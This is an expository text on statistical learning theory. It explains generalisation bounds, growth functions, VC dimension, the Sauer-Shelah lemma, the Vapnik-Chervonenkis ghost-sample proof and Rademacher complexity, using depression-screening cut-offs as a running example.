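# Growth functions and pseudo-dimension: measuring the complexity of a class of rules, and when the resulting bounds are vacuous

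## What does a generalisation bound promise, and when is it vacuous?

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule that fits past examples will also work on new cases. It began in Russia in the 1960s, and its best-known results are generalisation bounds, which guarantee that a rule's error on new data will exceed its error on the examples by at most a stated amount. That amount depends on how rich a set of rules the learner chose from. The growth function measures richness for rules that answer yes or no, and the pseudo-dimension does the same for rules that output a number. Both refine a cruder measure, the number of rules. We start with the cruder measure because the proof of its bound takes only a few lines.

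### Predicting from a single measurement

The PHQ-9 is a nine-item questionnaire that doctors use to screen for depression. Each patient gets a whole-number score from 0 to 27, and a clinic flags everyone whose score reaches a cut-off, traditionally 10. Only a diagnostic interview can establish whether a flagged patient has major depression. To choose a good cut-off, a researcher therefore collects data from patients who have had both the questionnaire and the interview.

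In learning theory, the score is the input x and the interview result is the label y, which is 1 for depression and 0 otherwise. A rule is a function from inputs to labels, here "answer 1 if the score is at least c". The class H is the set of rules from which the learner chooses, and it must be fixed before the learner sees the data. The cut-offs from 0 to 28 give a class of 29 rules, from "flag everyone" to "flag no one". The sample consists of m pairs (x, y), assumed to be independent draws from one fixed, unknown distribution.

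The theory assumes nothing else about that distribution, but independence is already a substantial assumption. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give drug discovery as a case that violates it, because chemists hand-pick the compounds they test and so don't test a random sample.

A loss function measures how bad each prediction is. The 0/1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A rule's risk is its average loss over the whole distribution, which under 0/1 loss is the probability that it gets the next patient wrong. Its training error is its average loss on the m patients in the sample. The researcher wants low risk but can compute only training error, so the obvious policy is to pick the rule in H with the lowest training error, which is called empirical risk minimisation.

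### A rule fixed in advance

Suppose a clinic adopts the cut-off 10 because the literature recommends it, and then tries it on m patients. The rule came before the data. Each patient is then a fresh trial in which the rule errs with probability equal to its risk, and the training error is the average of m such trials. Hoeffding, in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963, reprinted 1994), limited how far an average of this kind can stray from its mean. If every loss lies between a and b, then

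P( |training error − risk| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp( −2mε² / (b − a)² ).

For 0/1 loss, the range b − a is 1, so it drops out of the bound. With 1,000 patients, the chance that the training error differs from the risk by more than five percentage points is at most 2 exp(−5), or about 1.3%. This holds for any distribution of scores and any amount of noise in the diagnoses.

### A rule chosen after seeing the data

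If the researcher picks the cut-off by its performance on those same patients, Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to the chosen rule. The proof requires the losses to be independent draws whose mean is the rule's risk, but choosing a rule for its low losses on this sample tends to make its average loss there lower than its risk.

If 1,000 rules each guess at random on ten examples, any given rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does is about 62%. When that happens, empirical risk minimisation will pick a rule with zero training error, although its risk is one half.

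The effect shows up in real screening data. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants and treated the pool as the entire population, so they knew the true accuracy of every cut-off. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes and chose the cut-off that performed best in each sample. Samples of 100 overstated the chosen cut-off's sensitivity (the share of depressed patients it catches) by 6.4 percentage points on average, and samples of 1,000 by 1.8. When they fixed the cut-off at 8 beforehand, the average discrepancy was 0.8 points at the smallest size and no more than 0.2 at the others.

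The 6.4 points reflect more than selection, because every sample is compared with the population's sensitivity at 8, and many samples picked another cut-off with a different true sensitivity. The samples that selected 8 give clearer evidence. They all used the same cut-off, with the same true sensitivity, yet they overstated that sensitivity on average, because a sample is more likely to select 8 when it makes 8 look better than it is.

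The researcher can avoid this problem by testing the chosen rule on fresh patients. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out that Hoeffding's inequality covers a learned rule if the test sample is independent of the sample that produced it. This is enough for many practical purposes. But data set aside for testing can't be used to learn the rule, and the guarantee covers only one rule, after it has been learned. The researcher can't use it to work out in advance how many patients to recruit, or how large a class of rules that number of patients can support.

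### The finite-class bound

The other solution is a guarantee that covers every rule in H at once, which is more than Hoeffding's inequality gives. If every rule's training error is close to its risk, then the chosen rule's is too, no matter how the learner chose it.

For a finite class this takes two steps. Fix ε and call a sample misleading for a rule if it puts that rule's training error more than ε away from its risk. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of drawing a sample that misleads about a given rule is at most 2 exp(−2ε²m). The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. Adding up over the |H| rules gives

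P( some rule in H is off by more than ε ) ≤ 2|H| exp(−2ε²m).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the chance of failure that the researcher will tolerate, and solving for ε turns this into a generalisation bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H satisfies

risk ≤ training error + √( ln(2|H|/δ) / 2m ).

With 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, 2|H|/δ is 40,000, and its natural logarithm is about 10.6. Dividing that logarithm by 20,000 and taking the square root gives ε ≈ 0.023. A rule that errs on 10% of the sample therefore errs on at most 12.3% of the population, unless the sample was one of the unlucky 5%. The table shows how ε changes with the size of the class and of the sample, again at δ = 0.05.

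| Rules in H | m = 100 | m = 1,000 | m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| 29 (the PHQ-9 cut-offs) | 0.188 | 0.059 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 0.230 | 0.073 | 0.023 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.296 | 0.094 | 0.030 |
| 2^64 | 0.490 | 0.155 | 0.049 |

Going from a thousand rules to a million raises ε only from 0.023 to 0.030, because ε depends on the number of rules through its logarithm. Halving ε, however, takes four times as many examples.

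The union bound is also a worst case that is usually too pessimistic (Lampert, 2018, *Statistical Machine Learning*). For example, a sample that misleads about the cut-off 8 will very often mislead about 9 as well, because the two rules disagree only on patients who score exactly 8, and the union bound counts such a sample twice.

The argument establishes a property called uniform convergence. A class has this property if, for every ε and δ, there is a sample size, the same for all distributions, beyond which every rule in the class has training error within ε of its risk, with probability at least 1 − δ. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) show in *Understanding Machine Learning* that, when this holds, empirical risk minimisation chooses a rule whose risk is within 2ε of the best in the class. The chosen rule's risk is at most its training error plus ε. Its training error is no higher than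 the best rule's, which is at most the best rule's risk plus ε. In the worked example, 2ε is 0.046.

### Infinitely many cut-offs

If a measurement on a continuous scale, such as the concentration of a substance in the blood, replaces the questionnaire, any real number can serve as a cut-off. |H| is then infinite, and so is the right-hand side of the finite-class bound, which makes the bound vacuous at every sample size.

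A computer that stores real numbers in 64 bits can represent at most 2^64 cut-offs. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use this count for a quick estimate, and the last row of the table shows that it gives a usable figure. They also note the drawback that the estimate depends on the machine. Storing the cut-off in 32 bits would shrink ε at 10,000 examples from 0.049 to 0.036, even though the patients and the test would be the same.

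The union bound causes this collapse. Glivenko and Cantelli proved in 1933 that the share of a sample lying below a cut-off converges to the true share for all cut-offs on the line at once. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, traces the later work on how fast this happens, which culminated in a sharp result by Massart in 1990. The chance that the sample share is off by more than ε at one or more cut-offs is at most 2 exp(−2ε²m). This is the same as Hoeffding's bound for a single cut-off, even though it covers infinitely many.

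Massart's inequality for shares below a cut-off can be extended to error rates. A cut-off rule can miss cases (depressed patients below the cut-off) or raise false alarms (healthy patients at or above it). The inequality applies to the frequency of each mistake, so with probability at least 1 − 4 exp(−2ε²m), the training error is within 2ε of the risk for every cut-off at once. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.030, the same as the finite-class bound gives for a million rules.

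So we should count the ways the class can label the sample, as the growth function does, rather than the number of rules, |H|. Rules that agree on the whole sample have the same training error. For example, moving a cut-off between two neighbouring measurements changes no prediction on the sample.

### When a bound is vacuous

Under 0/1 loss, no rule can have a risk above 1, so an upper bound of 1 or more on the risk gives no information and is called vacuous. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a guarantee that a network will misread fewer than 500% of new handwritten digits. The bound on the risk is the training error plus the gap allowed between the two. A gap of 0.9 therefore gives a vacuous bound of 1.1 for a rule with a training error of 0.2, but an only slightly informative bound of 0.9 for a rule with a training error of zero.

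For a loss that ranges from 0 to M, the risk is at most M, so an upper bound of M or more is vacuous. Hoeffding's inequality with b − a = M multiplies the finite-class ε by M, so changing the units of the loss doesn't affect whether the bound is vacuous. If the loss has no upper limit, as with squared error on unlimited outputs, any finite bound on the risk is informative, but Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies.

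A bound can be non-vacuous and still be too weak to use. About 10% of the people studied by Levis and colleagues were depressed, so a rule that flags no one on the PHQ-9 would be wrong for about 10% of them. No clinic would want a guarantee of "at most 40% errors", even though it is not vacuous.

### What a vacuous bound leaves open

Whether a bound is vacuous depends on the formula and the sample size, so a class can have a vacuous bound and still have uniform convergence. With 1,000 rules and five examples, the finite-class formula gives an ε of 1.03, which is vacuous. With 10,000 examples it gives 0.023, and the class has uniform convergence, as every finite class does. For the real-valued cut-offs, the finite-class bound is infinite for every m, yet uniform convergence holds at nearly the one-rule rate.

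When uniform convergence fails for a class H, some rule in H can look much better or worse on the sample than it really is, however large the sample. The rule the learner chooses may still generalise well. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed a linear rule whose inputs have a few informative coordinates and far more that are pure noise. After training, the rule classifies almost all new examples correctly. But reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set gives an equally probable sample on which the rule gets every example wrong. A uniform guarantee must also cover this rule on this sample, so it is nearly vacuous even if the class contains only the rules that the training procedure would actually produce.

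Uniform convergence does not guarantee that the learned rule predicts well. If the labels are fair coin flips and H contains only the two rules "always 1" and "always 0", training error and risk will agree closely, at about one half. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf define good generalisation as a small gap between the two, so a rule can generalise well and still be wrong half the time.

These distinctions matter most in practice for neural networks. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, observed that on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 72 units in the first layer are enough to make the classical bounds vacuous. Much larger networks classify those digits well. A vacuous bound is not evidence that such a network will fail on new digits, but we can't use it to explain why the network succeeds. Dziugaite and Roy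 also computed bounds below 1 for networks with randomised weights, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) extends such guarantees to unmodified trained networks.

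## What does the growth function count, and how fast can it grow?

Suppose a laboratory measures a substance in the blood of five patients and gets concentrations of 1.2, 2.0, 2.9, 3.4 and 5.1. Every cut-off above 2.0 and up to 2.9 flags the same three patients. The class of all cut-offs is infinite, but it labels these patients in only six ways, from flagging all five to flagging nobody, so on this sample it is equivalent to a class of six rules.

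### The definition

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, working in Moscow, announced a theory built on this count in 1968 and published the proofs three years later. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, start from a fixed sample of inputs x₁, …, xₘ. Each rule h in the class H turns the sample into a string of m labels, h(x₁), …, h(xₘ). They call the number of different strings the index of the class on that sample. The growth function is the largest index that any sample of size m can give:

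Π(m) = max over all x₁, …, xₘ of the number of distinct strings (h(x₁), …, h(xₘ)) with h in H.

Π(m) does not depend on the true labels y, or on the distribution of patients, because the maximum is over all samples, however unlikely. A researcher can therefore work out Π(m) before collecting any data. But Π(m) may exceed the count on the sample collected. If two of the five patients had the same concentration, the cut-offs could label the group in only five ways, but Π(5) would still be 6.

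Π(m) cannot exceed 2^m, since each of the m points gets one of two labels. For a finite class it also cannot exceed |H|, since each rule produces one string. For the 29 cut-offs on the PHQ-9, Π(m) is m + 1 for samples of up to 28 patients and 29 for larger samples, because the questionnaire has only 28 possible scores.

### Some standard classes

A cut-off on a continuous scale can fall in m + 1 places relative to m different measurements: below all of them, between two neighbours, or above all of them. So Π(m) = m + 1.

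Now suppose each rule gives label 1 to everything inside an interval, as when a doctor looks for readings in a particular range. The points with label 1 must form an unbroken run. A non-empty run is determined by its first and last points, which gives m(m + 1)/2 possibilities, and the empty run adds one more, so Π(m) = m(m + 1)/2 + 1.

Labellings are harder to count for half-spaces. Suppose each patient has n measurements, and a rule gives each measurement a weight and answers 1 if the weighted sum reaches 1. Vapnik and Chervonenkis count the labellings by exchanging the roles of patients and rules. A rule is a list of n weights, so it is a point in n-dimensional space. For a given patient, the weights that put the sum at exactly 1 form a hyperplane in that space (a line if n = 2, a plane if n = 3). Rules on one side of the hyperplane flag the patient and rules on the other side do not. With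 m patients there are m hyperplanes, which divide the space into regions. Two rules in the same region label every patient alike, so the number of labellings is the number of regions.

Write Φ(n, m) for the largest number of regions that m hyperplanes can make in n dimensions. When we add the last hyperplane, the m − 1 earlier ones cut it into at most Φ(n − 1, m − 1) pieces, because the new hyperplane is itself a space of n − 1 dimensions. Each piece splits one old region in two. Hence

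Φ(n, m) = Φ(n, m − 1) + Φ(n − 1, m − 1), with Φ(0, m) = Φ(n, 0) = 1.

For lines in the plane this gives 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16 and so on. The solution is Φ(n, m) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n), where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m.

These half-spaces never contain the origin, because every weighted sum is 0 there. If the threshold and the flagged side can also vary, the class produces more labellings, up to 2[C(m − 1, 0) + … + C(m − 1, n)], which is m² − m + 2 in the plane. This formula is based on a theorem about hyperplanes through a common point. Cover and Efron trace the theorem to Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Schläfli, who later extended it to any number of dimensions.

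At the other extreme, Vapnik and Chervonenkis consider all open subsets of the segment from 0 to 1. For any labelling of m points, each point labelled 1 has an open interval around it small enough to miss the other points. The union of these intervals is an open set containing exactly the points labelled 1, so Π(m) = 2^m for every m.

A class with a single adjustable number can produce every labelling of arbitrarily many points. Mohri's *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets* gives the example of sine functions, where the learner chooses ω and the rule labels x as 1 if sin(ωx) is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose we want to give the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 the labels 1, 0 and 1. Setting ω = 101π makes ωx equal to 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, and the sines are positive, negative and positive. In general, for points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, we set ω = π(1 + the sum of 1/x over the points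 that should get a 0). This works for any number of these points and any labels, so we can't use the number of parameters to bound the number of labellings.

| Class | Π(m) | m = 3 | m = 10 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs on a line | m + 1 | 4 | 11 | 101 |
| Intervals on a line | m(m + 1)/2 + 1 | 7 | 56 | 5,051 |
| Half-planes, any threshold, either side | m² − m + 2 | 8 | 92 | 9,902 |
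| Open subsets of [0, 1] | 2^m | 8 | 1,024 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

### Shattering and the VC dimension

Half-planes and open sets both produce all eight labellings of three points, but half-planes produce only 92 of the 1,024 labellings of ten points. The sample size m at which a class first produces fewer than 2^m labellings limits its growth at every larger size. The last size before that happens is called the VC dimension.

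A class shatters a set of m points if it produces all 2^m labellings of them. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, which is the largest m for which Π(m) = 2^m. If there is no largest m, the VC dimension is infinite. A class that shatters a set also shatters every subset, so if the VC dimension is d, Π(m) equals 2^m for every m up to d and is less than 2^m for every larger m.

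Intervals have VC dimension 2 because they shatter a pair of points but no set of three. For two points a < b, one interval contains both, another only a, another only b, and another neither, which gives all four labellings. For any three points a < b < c, no interval produces the labels 1, 0, 1, because an interval that contains a and c also contains b.

To show that the VC dimension is at least d, we only need to find one set of d points that the class shatters. To show that it is at most d, we have to prove that the class shatters no set of d + 1 points, which is usually harder. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* notes that a class of VC dimension d typically does not shatter every set of d points. For example, half-planes shatter the corners of a triangle, but if three points lie on a line, no half-plane contains the outer two without the middle one.

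Half-planes cannot shatter any set of four points in the plane. If the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, every half-plane that contains those three also contains it. So the VC dimension of half-planes is 3.

The VC dimension of half-spaces in n dimensions is n + 1. Kakade, in *Growth Functions and the VC dimension*, proves the upper limit with Radon's lemma, which states that any n + 2 points in n-dimensional space can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. The convex hull of a group is the smallest convex set that contains it. If a half-space labeled one group 1 and the other 0, it would contain the whole hull of the first group, and the region outside it would contain the whole hull of the second. A point in the overlap would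 have to lie both inside and outside the half-space, so no half-space can produce this labeling.

Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4. They shatter four points arranged in a diamond, but they shatter no set of five points, because any rectangle that contains a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point also contains the rest. Convex polygons with no limit on the number of corners have infinite VC dimension, because they shatter any m points on a circle. The polygon whose corners are the points that should get a 1 leaves out all the others. If fewer than three points should get a 1, a thin polygon can be used instead.

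### The Sauer-Shelah lemma

Suppose we know only that a class has VC dimension 3. Then on every set of four points, it misses at least one of the 16 possible labellings. If we split 100 points into 25 groups of four, the class produces at most 15 labellings of each group, and so at most 15^25 labellings of all 100 points. This bound is about 2.5 × 10^29, which is about a fifth of the 2^100 possible labellings.

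The true limit is 166,751. It comes from the Sauer-Shelah lemma: if H has VC dimension d, then for every m

Π(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d).

Let S(m, d) denote the sum on the right. The proof is by induction on the number of points, m. If d = 0, the class can't give any point both labels, so it produces only one labelling, and S(m, 0) = 1. If m = 1 and d is at least 1, there are at most two labellings, and S(1, d) = 2.

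For larger m, suppose we list the labellings that the class produces on any m points, then drop the last point's label from each. Each distinct shortened labelling comes from two labellings in the list if the class allows both labels for the last point alongside it, and from one otherwise. Let a be the number of shortened labellings that come from one, and b the number that come from two. The full list has a + 2b entries, which we can write as (a + b) + b.

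The a + b shortened labellings are the ones the class produces on m − 1 points. They shatter no set of more than d points, so by the induction hypothesis there are at most S(m − 1, d) of them.

The b labellings that extend in two ways shatter at most d − 1 points. If they shattered a set of d points, each of the 2^d patterns on that set would occur with both a 0 and a 1 on the dropped point, so the class would shatter d + 1 points, contrary to assumption. Therefore b is at most S(m − 1, d − 1).

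The total is at most S(m − 1, d) + S(m − 1, d − 1). This equals S(m, d) by Pascal's rule, C(m, i) = C(m − 1, i) + C(m − 1, i − 1), which completes the proof.

Intervals on three points show the split at work:

| Labels of the first two points | Third point can get 0 | Third point can get 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | yes | yes |
| 0, 1 | yes | yes |
| 1, 1 | yes | yes |
| 1, 0 | yes | no |

Here a = 1 and b = 3, so the total is a + 2b = 7. The proof requires that the three labellings that extend in two ways do not shatter the first two points, and they don't, because (1, 0) is not among them.

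S(m, d) satisfies the same recurrence as the number of regions between hyperplanes, and S(m, d) = Φ(d, m). The half-spaces in d dimensions that Vapnik and Chervonenkis used have VC dimension d and produce exactly this many labellings. Improving the lemma therefore requires assuming more about the class than its VC dimension.

*Traces of Finite Sets* (Füredi and Pach, 1992) presents another proof, found independently by Frankl and Alon, that shows more clearly than the induction why a sum of binomial coefficients appears. We list the labellings and pick one of the points. In every labelling that has a 1 there, we change it to a 0, unless the resulting labelling is already in the list. We cycle through all the points in this way until nothing changes. The list never gets shorter, and no set becomes shattered that wasn't shattered before. In the final list, changing any 1 to a 0 always gives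 another labelling in the list. So if the list contains a labelling with k ones, it also contains all 2^k patterns on those k points, which means that it shatters them. Therefore no labelling in the final list has more than d ones, and S(m, d) is the number of strings of length m with at most d ones.

*VC-Dimension vs Degree* (2025) gives a new proof that works with the labellings the class misses. It uses polynomials of degree at most m − d − 1 in m variables, evaluated on strings of zeros and ones. The key step is to show that if such a polynomial is zero on every missing labelling, it is zero everywhere. The number of missing labellings is therefore at least the dimension of the space of these polynomials, which is C(m, 0) + … + C(m, m − d − 1). For d = 3 and m = 10, the class misses at least 848 of the 1,024 labellings, so it produces at most 176.

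### A simpler form, and some numbers

Sums of binomial coefficients are awkward in formulas, so most authors replace them with a slightly larger power. For m ≥ d ≥ 1,

S(m, d) ≤ (em/d)^d, where e ≈ 2.718.

To see this, we multiply each term C(m, i) by (m/d)^(d − i), which is at least 1, and then extend the sum to i = m. By the binomial theorem, the result is (m/d)^d (1 + d/m)^m. The last factor is at most e^d.

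For VC dimension 3 the figures are:

| m | S(m, 3) | (em/3)³ | 2^m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 48 | 16 |
| 10 | 176 | 744 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 166,751 | about 744,000 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

The simpler form is too large by a factor of more than four at m = 10 and m = 100, and at m = 4 it exceeds the trivial limit of 16. For large samples this excess matters little, because generalisation bounds use the logarithm of the count. The natural logarithms of 166,751 and 744,000 are 12.0 and 13.5, compared with 69.3 for 2^100.

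### Two kinds of growth and nothing between

Growth functions therefore come in only two kinds. If the VC dimension is infinite, Π(m) = 2^m for every m. If it is a finite number d, Π(m) is at most (em/d)^d for m ≥ d, a polynomial in m. No class has a growth function like 1.1^m or 2^√m, which for large m are far above any polynomial and far below 2^m. If every set of some particular size has at least one labelling that the class misses, the class misses nearly all labellings of any large enough sample.

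According to *A Sauer-Shelah-Perles Lemma for Lattices* (2018), many applications of the lemma come from this dichotomy. In learning theory, the dichotomy determines whether replacing |H| with a count of labellings helps. The logarithm of a polynomial in m grows much more slowly than m, so a bound that divides it by m eventually becomes small, but the logarithm of 2^m is proportional to m, so the same bound does not shrink.

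Polynomial growth may set in only when the sample is very large. For a class with VC dimension d = 50, S(100, 50) is still 54% of 2^100 at 100 examples. With 50 examples or fewer, the growth function is identical to that of a class with infinite VC dimension. In practice, therefore, the sample size matters relative to d.

### Who proved the lemma

The lemma is named after Sauer and Shelah, who both published it in 1972, but Vapnik and Chervonenkis had a version of it earlier. According to the 2015 reprint of their work, they had a draft of their results in July 1966, and the journal received the full paper in May 1969. Their 1968 announcement, which Bottou describes in *In hindsight*, had to fit into three pages. It states the combinatorial theorem without proof and gives the growth function for three classes, but does not yet explicitly define the VC dimension.

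The 1971 version is slightly weaker than Sauer's. It shows that a class of VC dimension d produces fewer than S(m, d + 1) labellings, which includes one more binomial term than necessary. With d = 3, the 1971 bound is fewer than 386 labellings of ten points, where Sauer's is at most 176. For 100 points, the bounds are fewer than 4,087,976 and at most 166,751. The dichotomy still follows from the weaker bound. The proof also drops one point and splits the labellings by how many ways they extend to it. *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma* credits Richard Dudley with noticing the difference between the two bounds and says it has minimal impact on learning theory.

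Sauer told Bottou that Paul Erdős had mentioned the question to him on a visit to Calgary, in a context Sauer no longer remembered. Sauer found a proof within a few weeks. Bottou suspects that the 1968 announcement, which Dudley reviewed in *Mathematical Reviews*, prompted Erdős's question, but says this can't be established with certainty. Shelah came to the result through mathematical logic. In *A Combinatorial Problem; Stability and Order for Models and Theories* (1972), he attributes the finite result to "Perles and I" and adds that Sauer proved it later and independently.

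### What the VC dimension leaves out

The VC dimension is a single number that is often easy to find, but it shows only where the growth function's sequence of values first drops below 2^m. Two classes with the same VC dimension can have growth functions that grow very differently after that point.

Cut-offs on a continuous scale and cut-offs on the PHQ-9 both have VC dimension 1. With 1,000 patients, the continuous cut-offs can produce 1,001 labellings and the questionnaire's cut-offs only 29. Half-planes have VC dimension 3, so the lemma's bound on their growth function rises like m³, but the function itself rises only like m². At 100 points the bound is 166,751 labellings, while half-planes produce at most 9,902.

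The VC density measures this long-run behaviour. It is roughly the smallest exponent r for which Π(m) grows no faster than m^r, and for half-planes it is 2. Aschenbrenner, Dolich and colleagues (2011) write in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis density in some theories without the independence property, I* that in many cases the density, rather than the dimension, is the decisive measure of how complex a family of sets is.

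The density never exceeds the VC dimension but can be far smaller, and *A Guide to NIP theories* (2012) notes that the density does not bound the dimension in general. For example, the class of all rules that answer 0 outside 20 fixed points has VC dimension 20. But it has only 2^20 rules, about a million, so its growth function stops rising and its density is 0. The lemma uses only d = 20, so its bound on the number of labellings of 100 points is more than 5 × 10^20.

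The density need not be a whole number. Basit and Tran (2025), in *On the shatter function of semilinear set systems*, prove that it is a whole number whenever linear equations and inequalities, in the inputs and the parameters together, define the class. Intervals and axis-parallel rectangles are examples. They contrast this with a class in which each rule gives label 1 to just two points of the plane, whose inner product must equal 1. No rule labels three points with a 1, so the VC dimension is 2, but the growth function rises like m^(4/3) because it depends on how often m points can lie on m lines.

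If the two points must instead lie at distance 1 from each other, the VC dimension is still 2, by an equally short argument. But the growth function is, up to a constant factor, the largest number of pairs at distance 1 among m points in the plane. Finding how fast this number grows is Erdős's unit distance problem, a famous problem in geometry.

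## How does the growth function turn into a bound?

The finite-class bound multiplies the probability bound from Hoeffding's inequality by the number of rules, |H|. We can't simply replace |H| with Π(m). Cut-offs of 2.1 and 2.8 label the five blood samples identically, so they have the same training error, but their risks differ if some people in the population have concentrations between the two. Rules that give the sample the same labelling can therefore have infinitely many different risks. The list of labellings also depends on the sample, whereas Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a rule fixed before the data arrived.

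Vapnik and Chervonenkis got around both problems by comparing the sample with a second sample instead of with the risk. This second sample, which later authors call the ghost sample, exists only in the proof.

### The ghost-sample proof

We want to limit the probability that, for at least one rule in H, the training error on the researcher's m examples differs from the risk by more than ε. To do this, we imagine drawing m more examples from the same distribution.

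Suppose the real sample is misleading for some rule h. The ghost sample is independent of the real one, so as far as the ghost sample is concerned, h was fixed in advance. Its error rate there has a variance of at most 1/(4m). Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the chance of a deviation in terms of the variance, then gives a chance of at most 1/(mε²) that this error rate is more than ε/2 away from the risk. If m is at least 2/ε², that chance is at most one half. So at least half the time, the ghost error rate is within ε/2 of the risk while the training error is more than ε away from it, and the two error rates differ by more than ε/2. Hence

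P( some rule is off by more than ε ) ≤ 2 P( some rule's error rates on the two samples differ by more than ε/2 ).

The right-hand side no longer contains the risk. It depends on a rule only through the labels the rule gives to the 2m points. The class can label those points in at most Π(2m) ways, so there are only finitely many cases to consider, even if the class contains infinitely many rules.

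The next step deals with the labellings' dependence on the data. We pair each real example with a ghost example and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide whether the two swap places. Swapping doesn't change the probability, because all 2m examples are independent draws from the same distribution. We then hold the 2m examples fixed, so that only the coins are random and the list of labellings is fixed before the first toss.

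For any one labelling, the difference between the two error rates is an average of m independent terms, one per pair. A term is 0 if the rule gets both examples right or both wrong, and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability. Since each term lies between −1 and +1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the difference exceeds ε/2 with probability at most 2 exp(−ε²m/8). Vapnik and Chervonenkis averaged over all (2m)! orderings of the points instead of swapping pairs, and got the same bound by what they call a "simple but long computation", which they left out.

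The union bound over at most Π(2m) labellings, together with the factor of 2 from the first step, gives the Vapnik-Chervonenkis inequality:

P( some rule in H is off by more than ε ) ≤ 4 Π(2m) exp(−ε²m/8).

The inequality holds even without the condition that m is at least 2/ε², because for smaller m the right-hand side is more than 3.

If we set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for ε, we get

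ε = √( 8 ln(4Π(2m)/δ) / m ).

By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, a class of finite VC dimension d has Π(2m) at most (2em/d)^d when 2m is at least d. The margin ε is then of order √(d ln(m/d)/m), which shrinks to zero as m grows, so every class of finite VC dimension has uniform convergence.

The inequality holds for every distribution. For a single distribution, Vapnik and Chervonenkis also showed that uniform convergence holds if and only if the expected log₂ of the number of ways the class can label a sample of size m, divided by m, tends to zero. For example, the class of all open subsets of the line has infinite VC dimension, but if the inputs are PHQ-9 scores, which take only 28 values, it can label a sample in at most 2^28 ways. The ratio is then at most 28/m, so training error converges to risk uniformly over the class for this distribution.

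### What generality costs

The simplest example in the 1971 paper is the class of rays, each the set of points up to some cut-off. With 10,000 measurements, Π(20,000) is 20,001. At δ = 0.05, the quantity inside the logarithm is about 1.6 million, its logarithm is 14.3, and ε is about 0.107. So with probability at least 95%, the share of the sample below each cut-off is within 10.7 percentage points of the true share, for all cut-offs at once.

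The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, whose history Reeve traces, gives a margin of 0.014 for the same class and sample. Bartl and Mendelson (2023), in *A uniform Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*, note that the factor of 2 in front of its exponential can't be improved. To guarantee the same margin, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis inequality requires about 810,000 measurements instead of 10,000.

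Most of this loss comes from the exponent, which is ε²m/8 in one inequality and 2ε²m in the other. This factor of 16 makes ε four times as large. Halving the deviation in the first step of the proof contributes a factor of four, and comparing two random samples, rather than one sample with a fixed number, contributes another four. The rest of the loss comes from the count of labellings, which raises the logarithm from 3.7 to 14.3 and roughly doubles ε again.

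The comparison slightly understates the value of the Vapnik-Chervonenkis inequality, which applies directly to any kind of event, including "the rule makes a mistake". For the error rates of cut-offs, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz route gave a margin of 0.030, while the Vapnik-Chervonenkis margin is still 0.107. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis inequality also works when the inputs have no order to exploit. For half-planes and the same 10,000 examples, the exact growth function gives an ε of 0.139. If we know only that the class has VC dimension 3, we get 0.164.

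### Matching random signs

The coin tosses in the proof suggest another way to measure how rich a class is: label the sample at random and see how well the best rule in the class fits those labels. Write the two labels as +1 and −1, and let σ₁, …, σₘ be independent fair coin tosses with the same two values. The Rademacher complexity of H on the sample is

the average over σ of max over h in H of (1/m)[σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₘh(xₘ)].

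The quantity in brackets, divided by m, is 1 when the rule matches every sign and 0 when it matches half of them. The complexity is therefore 1 minus twice the average error rate of the best-fitting rule on random labels. A single rule has complexity 0, and a class that shatters the sample has complexity 1. Cut-offs on three patients match four of the eight labellings perfectly and score 1 on each. On the other four, the best cut-off gets two of the three patients right and scores 1/3. The complexity is the average score over all eight labellings, 2/3.

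Mohri shows how this quantity controls generalisation. The worst gap is the largest amount by which any rule's risk exceeds its training error. A rule's risk is its expected error rate on a ghost sample, so the expected worst gap is at most the expected worst difference between error rates on the ghost and training samples. Randomly swapping points between the two samples turns that difference into a sum with random signs, which splits into one sum for each sample. Each contributes half the Rademacher complexity, because the 0/1 loss of a rule with labels of ±1 is (1 − yh(x))/2. The expected worst gap is therefore at most the Rademacher complexity averaged over samples.

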